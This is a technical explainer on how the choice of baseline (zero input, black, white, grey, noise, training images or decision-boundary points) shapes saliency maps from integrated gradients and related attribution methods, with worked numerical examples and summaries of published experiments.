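# Choosing a baseline for saliency explanations: zero input, blurred image, and background colour as features

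## What a baseline is and which saliency methods need one

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, stored as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as goldfinch or soup bowl. A saliency map is a picture that scores each pixel or region of the image by how much it mattered to one of those outputs. The score for a single input feature is its attribution. In a photograph the features are normally the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and researchers usually add the three attributions together before drawing the map. Engineers use the maps to debug models. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) drew them over retinal photographs, where an eye specialist can check whether a classifier's grade of diabetic retinopathy depended on the lesions.

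A pixel mattered if the output would have been different had the pixel been different, but this has no definite meaning until someone specifies the pixel's alternative value. Sundararajan and colleagues start from how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. This comparison is hard to make for images because a network expects a fixed number of inputs. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that current architectures offer no way to remove an input without retraining. The usual workaround is to replace it with another value. The baseline, written $x'$, is the reference input that supplies these replacement values. It has the same size as the explained image and is meant to carry no information. The most common choice is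 an input of all zeros, whose colour depends on how the software encodes images.

A model with two features shows how much attributions can depend on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the model $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. Against the baseline $(0, 0)$, raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and integrated gradients, the method described below, gives each feature 1/2 of the credit. Against the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature already has its final value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. The model and prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong, because each is relative to a different baseline.

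### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) is an attribution method that sums the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Write $F$ for the output of interest, $x$ for the image and $x'$ for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

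The first factor is the change in feature $i$ from its baseline value to its value in the image. The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a blend of the baseline and the image, equal to the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the image at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, the blends are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black up to its own. The partial derivative is the rate at which the output rises as feature $i$ rises, measured at one blend. The integral averages this rate over all the blends, and the attribution is the change in the feature multiplied by that average.

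A feature with the same value in the image and in the baseline therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero, however strongly it affects the model's output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, the first factor is $0 - 0$, so blood sugar gets no share of the predicted risk.

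Why average the slope along a path, when the slope at the image itself is so much cheaper? The reason is saturation: once a model is confident, its output often stops responding to small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a model of one variable,

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At the input $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the plain gradient gives the only feature in the model an attribution of zero. IG with baseline 0 passes through the climb. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, the average is 1/2, and the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, the full change in output. Real networks have the same shape. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature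 Attribution Baselines*, the output of Inception V4, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, rises early on the way from baseline to image and is nearly flat for the rest.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced blends. For the model above, five steps give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96, while the true value is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral for real networks.

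Integrated gradients (IG) has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof follows the path from $x'$ to $x$ in small steps. In each step, every feature changes a little, and that change multiplied by the feature's slope gives its contribution to the change in output. Adding the contributions of all features gives the whole change in output for that step, and adding these changes over all steps gives the whole change from $F(x')$ to $F(x)$. IG is the same double sum with each feature's share kept separate. If the attributions from a run miss the total by a wide margin, using more steps corrects this.

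Completeness also means that a map explains the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. A reader can treat the attributions as shares of the output itself only when $F(x')$ is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that the baseline has a near-zero score, and report that the black image passes for image models. They rightly ask for a complete absence of signal as well. A small, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but that picture would be a bad baseline for explaining an elephant because features of the microscope would appear in the map. This second requirement is harder to check because nobody has a test for it as simple as reading off a score.

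The straight line from $x'$ to $x$ is also a choice, since any smooth path between them gives attributions with the same total but may divide that total differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry, meaning that two features should get equal credit if they play identical roles in the model and have equal values in the image and in the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four sets of conditions that single out IG within a class of methods. None of this helps in choosing $x'$, and completeness, for example, holds for every baseline.

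### Small changes and whole contributions

The plain gradient needs no baseline and measures a different quantity from IG. For a one-pixel image with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 and the linear model $F(x) = 5x + 1$, the gradient is 5 at every brightness. At $x = 0.2$, the output is 2, and IG gives $(0.2 - 0) \times 5 = 1$ with baseline 0 and $(0.2 - 1) \times 5 = -4$ with baseline 1.

All three numbers are correct. The 5 is how fast the output would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. The 1 is how much higher the output is at the pixel's actual brightness of 0.2 than it would be at 0, and the −4 is how much lower it is than it would be at 1.

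Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second kind global, and they give an example in which the two rank features in opposite orders. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. Somebody deciding where to put new money should look at the gradient, which is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second. But if the investor has already put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, then compared with investing nothing, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 and the second contributes 10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, which is inconsistent with its total.) Most people who look at a saliency map probably want the global kind of attribution, which measures the contribution of what is in the picture and needs a baseline.

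### Where each method keeps its baseline

The main families of methods differ in where they use the baseline. The table shows the results of applying one method from each family to the flat-topped model from above, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, first with baseline 0 and then with baseline 1.

| Method | Attribution | Baseline | Result, $x' = 0$ | Result, $x' = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
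| Plain gradient | slope at the input | none | 0 | 0 (no baseline to set) |
| Gradient times input | input value × slope at the input | implicit, always zero | 0 | cannot be set |
| IG | distance from baseline × average slope on the path | explicit | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | distance from baseline × a slope built from differences | explicit | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | output minus output with the feature replaced | the replacement value | 1 | 0 |

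DeepLIFT, like IG, takes the baseline as an argument. It runs both the image and the baseline through the network and records the value of every internal unit each time. It then works back from the output to the pixels, replacing the slope of each nonlinear unit with the difference in the unit's output between the two runs divided by the difference in its input. This takes one pass instead of IG's many steps. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods correlated very highly, except on networks that multiply features together, where DeepLIFT loses completeness.

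Sources disagree on whether gradient times input needs a baseline. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* for Captum, a widely used software library for explaining models, lists the method as not requiring one. That is true of the software, since the user doesn't supply a baseline. But Ancona and colleagues read the method as a comparison with zero, and the algebra supports this reading. With $x' = 0$ and a single step, the IG formula reduces to $x_i$ times the slope at the image.

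Gradient times input exactly matches IG from zero for some networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Doubling every input to such a network doubles the output, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the image, and averaging it changes nothing. Sarpong and Commey list gradient times input as complete only for linear models, but it is also complete for these networks. The flat-topped model has bias terms, and for that model gradient times input gives 0 while IG from zero gives 1.

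Occlusion covers part of the image and records how far the output falls. In the version that Ancona and colleagues describe, a grey patch slides over the picture. The size of the patch also affects the result, and in their example only the larger patches put the focus on the main subject. Mask methods do the same with a grid of numbers $z$ between 0 and 1, one per pixel, and feed the model the mixture $z x + (1 - z) x'$. Where $z$ is 0, the pixel is replaced by the matching pixel of $x'$, which can be grey, zero or a blurred copy of the picture. Each of these replacements is a baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods as ways of simulating the removal of features, and lists the manner of removal as one of the three choices that define a method.

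Occlusion replaces features with their baseline values one at a time, so it can count the same change in output more than once, which IG avoids. In the model $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion attributes 1 to each feature, and the attributions sum to 2 for an output of 1.

The plain gradient, which Captum and some papers call simply "saliency", needs no baseline because it measures how the output responds to small changes to the image. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* interprets a positive gradient at a pixel to mean that raising its colour value would raise the predicted class probability. Someone who wants to avoid choosing a baseline can use the plain gradient, but it has the saturation problem and doesn't describe the effect of larger changes.

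### Inputs unlike the training data

Every method with a baseline runs the model on artificial images. These can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output for them may mean little. The baseline itself can be out-of-distribution, as can a blend of the baseline and the input, or a photo of a dog with a grey square over its head. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to tests that alter the pixels with the highest attributions, since the score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike the training data. Sarpong and Commey raise the same concern about IG, whose straight line from a zero baseline can begin well outside the data, where training did not constrain the gradients. The model $x_1 x_2$ shows that this problem can affect some methods more than others. Suppose the two features were always equal in the training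 data. IG from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ then evaluates only equal pairs, while occlusion has to evaluate $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, which never occur. A model trained on equal pairs could return either 0 or 50 at those two points and behave the same on real data, but the occlusion scores would be very different.

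## Which colour a zero-valued input stands for

The colour that zero represents depends on the input encoding, which is the rule that turns colours into the numbers the model receives, including any shift or scaling. An image file normally stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Developers usually rescale these numbers before training, in several ways, so an input of all zeros is a different picture for different models.

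| Input encoding | Black becomes | White becomes | An all-zero input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | black |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 | mid-grey |
| −1 to 0 | −1 | 0 | white |
| 0 to 1, inverted | 1 | 0 | white |
| ImageNet standardisation | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 | the mean colour, about 124, 116, 104 out of 255 |

Many image classifiers take pixel values normalised with statistics from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The developer scales each colour channel to the range 0 to 1, subtracts the channel's average over the collection (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by its standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). A pixel becomes zero in all three channels only if it has the average colour, a slightly brownish grey. For black, the red channel becomes (0 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about −2.12.

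Papers on saliency don't always distinguish an input value from the colour it stands for. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) equates the zero baseline for images with a fully black image, and *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists the all-zeros image as black and the all-ones image as white. Of the encodings in the table, only the one from 0 to 1 fits these descriptions. Ancona and colleagues also used a zero baseline, but they had scaled their pixel values to between −1 and 1, so their baseline was mid-grey.

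The arguments for a zero baseline differ from those for a black one. If a network has no bias terms and its activation functions all pass through the origin, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero for every class, whatever colour zero represents. Ancona and colleagues add that the output is often near zero even with bias terms, and call the choice of zero reasonable, although arbitrary. For text models, which represent each word as a list of numbers, Sundararajan and colleagues similarly argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with numbers close to zero. They argue for black on the grounds that people see a black image as containing no objects. They concede that an image of random noise has the same property, but suggest that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

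The two arguments recommend the same baseline only when the encoding maps black to zero. The argument for black also depends on the task. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) points out that people choose such baselines by intuition about what is uninformative, and gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones. A black image clearly belongs to one of that classifier's two classes.

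### The same picture with five baselines

In an example greyscale picture, brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The background has brightness 0.8 everywhere and the object has brightness 0.2. The model measures contrast as the mean brightness of the background minus that of the object, so its output is 0.6.

This model is linear, so its gradient is constant along the path that integrated gradients (IG) follows. The output rises by 1 per unit increase in the brightness of the whole background, and falls by 1 per unit increase in the brightness of the whole object. With a uniform baseline of brightness $c$, the attributions of the background pixels add up to $0.8 - c$, and those of the object pixels add up to $(0.2 - c) \times (-1) = c - 0.2$.

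| Baseline | Background's share | Object's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| White, 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Grey, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The background's own colour, 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The object's own colour, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The total is the same because $c$ cancels when the two shares are added. A uniform picture has no contrast, so the model's output is zero for all five baselines, and the usual advice to pick a baseline with a near-zero score gives no reason to prefer one of them. Each row is correct relative to its own baseline. The object is slightly brighter than black, which reduces the contrast by 0.2. Compared with white, the object's darkness contributes more than the total contrast, and the slightly dull background subtracts 0.2.

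A saliency map shows attribution per pixel, which adds another distortion. If the background has 75 pixels and the object has 25, the equal shares in the grey row come to 0.004 per background pixel and 0.012 per object pixel, so the object looks three times as important as the background.

Now suppose the developer keeps the line of code that sets the baseline to zero but changes the encoding, adjusting the model so that it still returns 0.6 for this picture. With an encoding from −1 to 1, the background becomes 0.6 and the object −0.6, and the adjusted model halves the difference between them. IG from zero gives $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to the background and $-0.6 \times -0.5 = 0.3$ to the object, as in the grey row. With an encoding from −1 to 0, the two brightnesses become −0.2 and −0.8, and IG from zero gives −0.2 to the background and 0.8 to the object, as in the white row. If this were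 the red channel of an ImageNet-standardised picture, the background would get 0.315 and the object 0.285.

### The constant-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) warned of this effect in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* and demonstrated it on a trained network. They used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. Their network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and took pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0, and made a second network for the shifted images by changing only the biases of the first layer.

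A unit in that layer multiplies the pixels $x$ by its weights $w$, adds up the results and adds its bias $b$. If $m$ is the shift, the new bias is $b - w^\top m$, and the shift drops out:

$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

For a single pixel with $w = 2$, $b = 1$ and $x = 0.3$, the sum is 1.6. After the shift the pixel is −0.7 and the bias is 3, and the sum is still 1.6. All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks give the same output for every picture, and both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Their gradients are identical too. (The cancellation is exact for this kind of network. Convolutional networks often surround the picture with a border of zeros, which has a colour of its own, and there the developer would have to shift the border as well.)

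Kindermans and colleagues propose that a saliency method should be exactly as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is, a requirement they call input invariance. This shift doesn't change the outputs, so it shouldn't change the saliency maps. The plain gradient met the requirement, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which look for the patterns in an image that activate the network's units. The two networks share their weights, and none of the three methods multiplies its result by the pixel values.

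The results were mixed for methods that divide the output among the pixels. The experiment included gradient times input, IG and Deep Taylor Decomposition. Deep Taylor Decomposition passes the output score back through the layers and divides it at each unit relative to a reference point. If that reference is zero, the method becomes an older one, layer-wise relevance propagation. PatternAttribution instead estimates the reference from how the training data vary.

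| Method and reference | Every pixel shifted by −1 | A checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | map changes | map changes |
| IG, zero vector | map changes | map changes |
| IG, black image | same map | map changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero | map changes | map changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did no better or worse than whichever method it averaged.

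In the original encoding the zero vector and the black image are the same list of numbers. After the shift they are opposites, since black is now −1 and zero is white. The first factor of the IG formula then has the following values for the two kinds of pixel:

| Pixel | Original encoding, zero vector | Shifted encoding, zero vector | Shifted encoding, black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 − 0 = −1 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
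| White stroke | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |

With the zero vector as the baseline, IG can give credit only to the white strokes in the original encoding and only to the black background in the shifted one. With the black image as the baseline, it gives the same attributions for both encodings. Kindermans and colleagues set every pixel of the black image to the smallest pixel value in the dataset, recomputing this value after the shift.

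That definition fails when the shift differs from pixel to pixel. For the last column of the results, the team added a checkerboard to every image and again corrected the biases. The dataset's smallest value is still a single number, but black now has different values on the light and dark squares, so a uniform baseline no longer represents a black picture, and the checkerboard appeared in the saliency maps.

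They then chose the shift so as to produce a particular false explanation. If $\hat{s}$ is the map that an attacker would like people to see, gradient times input returns exactly that map for one chosen image when

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

The attacker's map was a hand-drawn cat, and the shift was limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, IG with either reference, and layer-wise relevance propagation all produced a visible cat as the explanation of a digit. PatternAttribution was unaffected, because adding the same picture to every training example doesn't change how the examples vary.

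### Shifting the baseline together with the input

For IG, a good reply to this criticism is that the baseline should shift with the input. If both move by $m$, the difference $(x + m) - (x' + m)$ is still $x - x'$. Every blend on the path also moves by $m$, and the corrected network has the same gradients at the shifted points as the original network had at the unshifted ones. The map therefore stays the same, whether $m$ is −1 everywhere, a checkerboard or an image of a cat.

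This property is older than IG. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved it for a family of path methods and called it affine scale invariance. Their proof transforms both ends of the path. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the example of temperature, whose attribution should not depend on whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds the condition that the input and the baseline must each be the same absolute temperature on both scales.

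Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each degree Celsius, the input is 25 °C and the baseline is 0 °C. The attribution is $25 \times 2 = 50$. In Fahrenheit, the input is 77, the baseline is 32 and the slope is 10/9, so the attribution is still $45 \times 10/9 = 50$. If the baseline is left at the number 0 after the switch to Fahrenheit, the attribution becomes about 85.6. That is the correct attribution for an unintended baseline of about −18 °C. In the MNIST experiment, the zero-vector baseline for IG similarly changed from black to white.

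So the experiment shows that "zero" is an incomplete description of a baseline, not that IG is unreliable under a change of encoding. It is safer to choose the baseline as a colour in the image file and pass it through the same preprocessing as the photograph. This also handles inverted encodings, where the smallest value in the dataset is white and the rule that Kindermans and colleagues used to find black would pick white instead. It also removes the cat from an IG map, because the preprocessing adds the cat to the baseline too.

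Users can't shift the baseline in gradient times input or layer-wise relevance propagation, because both have zero built in. The maps these methods produce therefore do depend on an arbitrary feature of the encoding. Shifting the baseline also doesn't help a reader who gets a map from someone else and doesn't know how that person prepared the images. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would spot a cat in the explanation of a digit, but that it's unclear how anyone would catch the same manipulation in a model for audio or language. They suggest normalising the data to undo the shift, which works for the shifts they tested, but they say it is not a general solution.

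Input invariance is also a weak requirement if researchers test it only with shifts, because shifts don't reveal sensitivity to scale. The plain gradient passed every shift comparison in the experiment, but in the temperature example it drops from 2 to about 1.11 when the thermometer changes scale. Changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 makes every gradient 255 times smaller, although the difference wouldn't be visible in a map that shows only relative strength. ImageNet standardisation divides the three channels by slightly different numbers, so it also changes their gradients relative to each other, by up to about 2%. None of these changes affects IG if the baseline is converted properly.

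None of this determines which colour to use as the baseline. IG is invariant with either a black or a white baseline, provided the colour is converted correctly, but the two baselines produce different maps.

### A missing pixel or a pixel of that colour

A baseline must be an input the model can accept, so it has some colour, and photographs may contain that colour too. IG gives pixels of that colour an attribution of zero, just as it does for the fatal blood sugar reading of 0 with an all-zero baseline. This can be misleading, as in the contrast model when the baseline is the background's own colour. The background then gets a share of 0, as it would if it had no effect on the output, but darkening it from 0.8 to 0.5 would halve the output from 0.6 to 0.3.

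Ancona and colleagues describe an input with the baseline value as inherently ambiguous, because it could be a valid input or a placeholder for a missing feature. Cooperative game theory, where the ideas behind IG come from, doesn't have this problem, because a participant is either in a coalition or not in it. Occlusion has the same ambiguity as IG, since covering a black part of the picture with a black patch changes nothing and gives that part a score of zero.

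The effect appears in real maps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a correctly classified killer whale whose black parts are missing from the IG map because the baseline was black. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, maps with a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) reports the same problem for black pixels in ImageNet photographs and notes that any constant baseline fails to highlight pixels of its own colour.

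A white baseline has the same drawback. In *Memory Wrap*, La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021) used IG to explain classifiers of house numbers photographed from the street. They chose a white baseline because white is a common background in that collection, and they report that their heatmaps missed white pixels as a result. The baseline suits dark numbers on white walls, but the collection also contains white numbers on dark backgrounds. For a white number on a black background, the maps highlighted the edges of the digits and not their insides, probably because the insides are pure white, like the baseline, while the edge pixels are partly grey.

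These forced zeros can also distort statistics computed from the maps. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained MNIST network's weights with random numbers and found that the absolute values of the IG attributions kept almost the same ranking, with a correlation near 1.0, which suggested that the maps had little to do with what the network had learned. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of IG's inventors, replied in *A Note About: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and that with a black baseline all those pixels get zero attribution from any network, trained or not. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of the entries, in the same positions, are set to zero.

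When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Most of what remained also came from the baseline. Under random weights, an attribution is roughly the pixel's brightness times a random number, and two maps made that way correlate at 0.424 on average. When they kept all the pixels and the signs of the attributions, the correlation dropped to 0. Their note explains the original correlation, which had looked so damaging, but they say it doesn't prove that IG maps are trustworthy.

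Empty pixels can be evidence for a prediction, which weakens the defence that forced zeros are intended behaviour when the baseline's colour stands for absence. Black seems to stand for absence on MNIST, if it does anywhere, because the background of a digit is empty. Yet Ancona and colleagues show an IG map of a handwritten zero with high attributions in the empty space in the middle, and they observe that the lack of strokes there may be good evidence for a zero rather than another digit. Those attributions appeared only because the baseline was mid-grey. A black baseline would have given those pixels exactly zero, and a grey baseline does the same to any pixel of that grey, which is why other proposals average over many baseline colours or use six colour channels so that no colour is all zeros.

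## References that do not favour one colour

A single-colour baseline gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour. The simplest way to avoid choosing arbitrarily between black and white is to use both.

### Averaging a black and a white map

The user runs integrated gradients (IG) on the same image twice, once from a black baseline and once from a white one, and averages the two maps pixel by pixel. In the contrast example, the background has brightness 0.8 and the object has brightness 0.2. The background gets an attribution of 0.8 from black and −0.2 from white, while the object gets −0.2 from black and 0.8 from white, so both average 0.3.

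A grey baseline gives the same shares, and for a linear model this is no coincidence. If the output rises by $w_i$ per unit of brightness in pixel $i$, IG attributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ to that pixel, and the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} w_i (x_i - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2} w_i (x_i - 1) = w_i \left(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The two runs together therefore give no more than a single run from mid-grey, which is now the colour that gets zero attribution. Adding more colours only moves the zero point to their average. For example, black, white and the background's own 0.8 average to 0.6, which gives the background 0.2 and the object 0.4. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that someone still has to decide which colours to average over, and why.

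Real networks are not linear, so the average of the black and white maps can differ from the grey map. Take a one-pixel model $F(x) = x^2$ at brightness 0.5. IG gives 0.25 from black and −0.75 from white, so the average is −0.25, while a grey baseline gives 0. Averaging gives the grey pixel some attribution, but the number is harder to interpret. By completeness, the averaged attributions add up to the output for the image minus the mean of the outputs for black and white. Some shade between black and white always gives that mean output, but which shade depends on the model. In this example the mean is 0.5, which the model outputs at a brightness of about 0.71 rather than at mid-grey.

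Many saliency maps show only the size of an attribution, so it also matters whether the user drops the signs before or after averaging. Dropping them first gives every pixel in a linear greyscale model an attribution of $\tfrac{1}{2}|w_i|$, because the distances from a pixel's brightness to black and to white always add up to 1. The map then shows half the gradient's magnitude, regardless of the pixel's brightness.

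### The farthest colour and random noise

Another way to avoid zeros is to give each pixel the valid value farthest from its own. The baseline is 1 where the brightness is below 0.5 and 0 where it is above, so $|x_i - x'_i|$ is always at least 0.5. In a colour image this applies to each channel separately. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls this the maximum distance baseline and rejects it as a representation of missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original image.

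In the contrast example, the background of 0.8 gets a black baseline and the object of 0.2 gets a white one, so the baseline has a contrast of −1. IG gives 0.8 to the background and 0.8 to the object, a total of 1.6 for a picture whose output is 0.6. The attributions account for the difference between the picture and an exaggerated negative of it. The baseline also switches from white to black at a brightness of 0.5. Two neighbouring pixels of brightness 0.49 and 0.51 look the same, but their baselines are white and black, and in a linear model with equal weights their attributions have opposite signs.

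A uniform noise baseline contains nothing of the image, since the user draws every pixel value at random from the valid range. Pixels whose draws land close to their own values get almost no attribution. For most brightnesses, one draw in ten falls within 0.05 of the pixel's value, so a single noise baseline leaves weak spots scattered over the map. Averaging the maps from many draws removes these spots. But the draws average 0.5, so for a linear model the averaged map is again the map from a grey baseline.

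Gaussian noise behaves differently because it is centred on the explained image. Each baseline pixel is the image's own pixel plus a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, cut off at the ends of the valid range. Without the cut-off, draws above and below the pixel's brightness would cancel on average, so a linear model's average attribution would be zero everywhere. As $\sigma$ grows, the cut-off matters more, and the baseline approaches uniform noise. With a small $\sigma$, the map only explains why the model's output differs between the photograph and slightly grainy copies of it.

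Averaging over Gaussian baselines is also similar to SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the image. One version of SmoothGrad multiplies each noisy image by the gradients at that image. With a Gaussian baseline, the multiplier is only the noise, and the gradients come from points along the path. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses this similarity to suggest why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. Independent noise disrupts this correlation, so each pixel gets credit separately.

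### Real photographs as references

Noise is unlike anything in the training data, and the same article asks whether it is reasonable to treat pixels as independent when they plainly are not. Expected gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, can use training images as baselines instead. If $D$ is the collection of reference images, the attribution of feature $i$ is

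$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws. For each draw, the computer picks a reference image $x'$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, blends the reference with the explained image in that proportion, and multiplies the gradient at the blend by the difference between the two images. With 500 gradient evaluations, expected gradients covers one point on each of 500 paths, while ordinary IG covers 500 points on a single path.

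Completeness still holds, but the attributions now add up to the output for the image minus the average output over the reference images. The estimate also converges more slowly, because it has to sample the references as well as the path. If a pixel's brightness varies across the collection with a standard deviation of 0.25, the mean of eight random references is typically off by about 0.09, and the mean of 500 by about 0.01. A sample as small as eight is realistic. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) used eight references with 16 steps each to compare expected gradients with other methods, and found it ahead of ordinary IG on some measures and behind on others.

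A modified set of handwritten digits shows the benefit of using real images as references. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a version in which the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the patch. Expected gradients highlighted the patch when the training images served as references. For the digit 0 the patch is black, so IG from a black baseline would have to give it zero attribution, however much the network depended on it. Expected gradients can still give it attribution because the patch is brighter in most of the reference images.

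This protection depends on the references varying at the right place. Suppose a shop trains the contrast model on product photographs that all have a background of 0.8, while the brightness of the objects averages 0.5. The average contrast is 0.3. Expected gradients gives the background 0 and the object 0.3, so the background again gets no credit, just as when the baseline is the background's own colour. For a linear model, replacing the references with their average image does not change the map. A mid-grey pixel therefore gets zero if half the references are black at that position and half are white, even though it gets a nonzero attribution against each reference individually.

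Using many unrelated photographs as references also changes what the map measures. If the input is a photograph of a goldfinch, one reference may have sky where the beak is and another may have part of a bus. The beak's attribution is the average effect of turning all these things into a beak, so it compares the beak with other content rather than with missing content. A reader can look at a black baseline and understand what the map is relative to, but can't do this with thousands of photographs. Any references that also show goldfinches pull the total attribution towards zero. Although both ends of each path are real photographs, the blends between them are double exposures, so the path still passes through images unlike the training data.

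Some fields have a more natural set of references to average over. Martino and Tschiatschek cite particle physics work by Jai Bardhan and colleagues, who averaged over background events (recorded collisions without the signal of interest) and got more meaningful attributions than with a zero reference. General photography has no equivalent set of images.

Weighted versions try to deal with poor references by scoring candidate baselines before averaging. Kien Tran Duc Tuan and colleagues make this proposal in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025), on the grounds that, as Martino and Tschiatschek summarise it, candidates are not all equally appropriate. In general form, the attribution becomes

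$$\sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{IG}_i(x; x'_j), \qquad \sum_j v_j = 1$$

where $v_j$ is the weight of baseline $x'_j$. Equal weights give the ordinary average. In the contrast example, a weight of 3/4 on black and 1/4 on white gives the background 0.55 and the object 0.05, and swapping the weights swaps the shares. The rule that sets the weights can therefore reverse the explanation, and it needs as much justification as a choice of colour would.

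### A neutral output instead of a neutral colour

A different group of proposals looks for neutrality in what the model returns. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, work with classifiers that have two classes and place the baseline on the decision boundary, where the classifier gives each class a probability of 1/2. They set three conditions for the best baseline:

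- it lies on the decision boundary;
- it lies within the region that the data occupy;
- it is the boundary point closest to the explained input.

Their search starts from an input and moves towards a random training example of the class the model currently considers less likely. It covers a fraction of the way equal to the gap between the predicted probability and 1/2. It then repeats this step, with a new example each time, until the probability is close enough to 1/2. For a one-pixel model whose probability equals the pixel's brightness, a search that starts at 0.9 and heads for an example at 0.1 moves 0.4 of the way and arrives at 0.58. The next step takes it to about 0.54, and later steps bring it closer to 0.5. Many searches produce a set of boundary points, and the user picks the nearest one.

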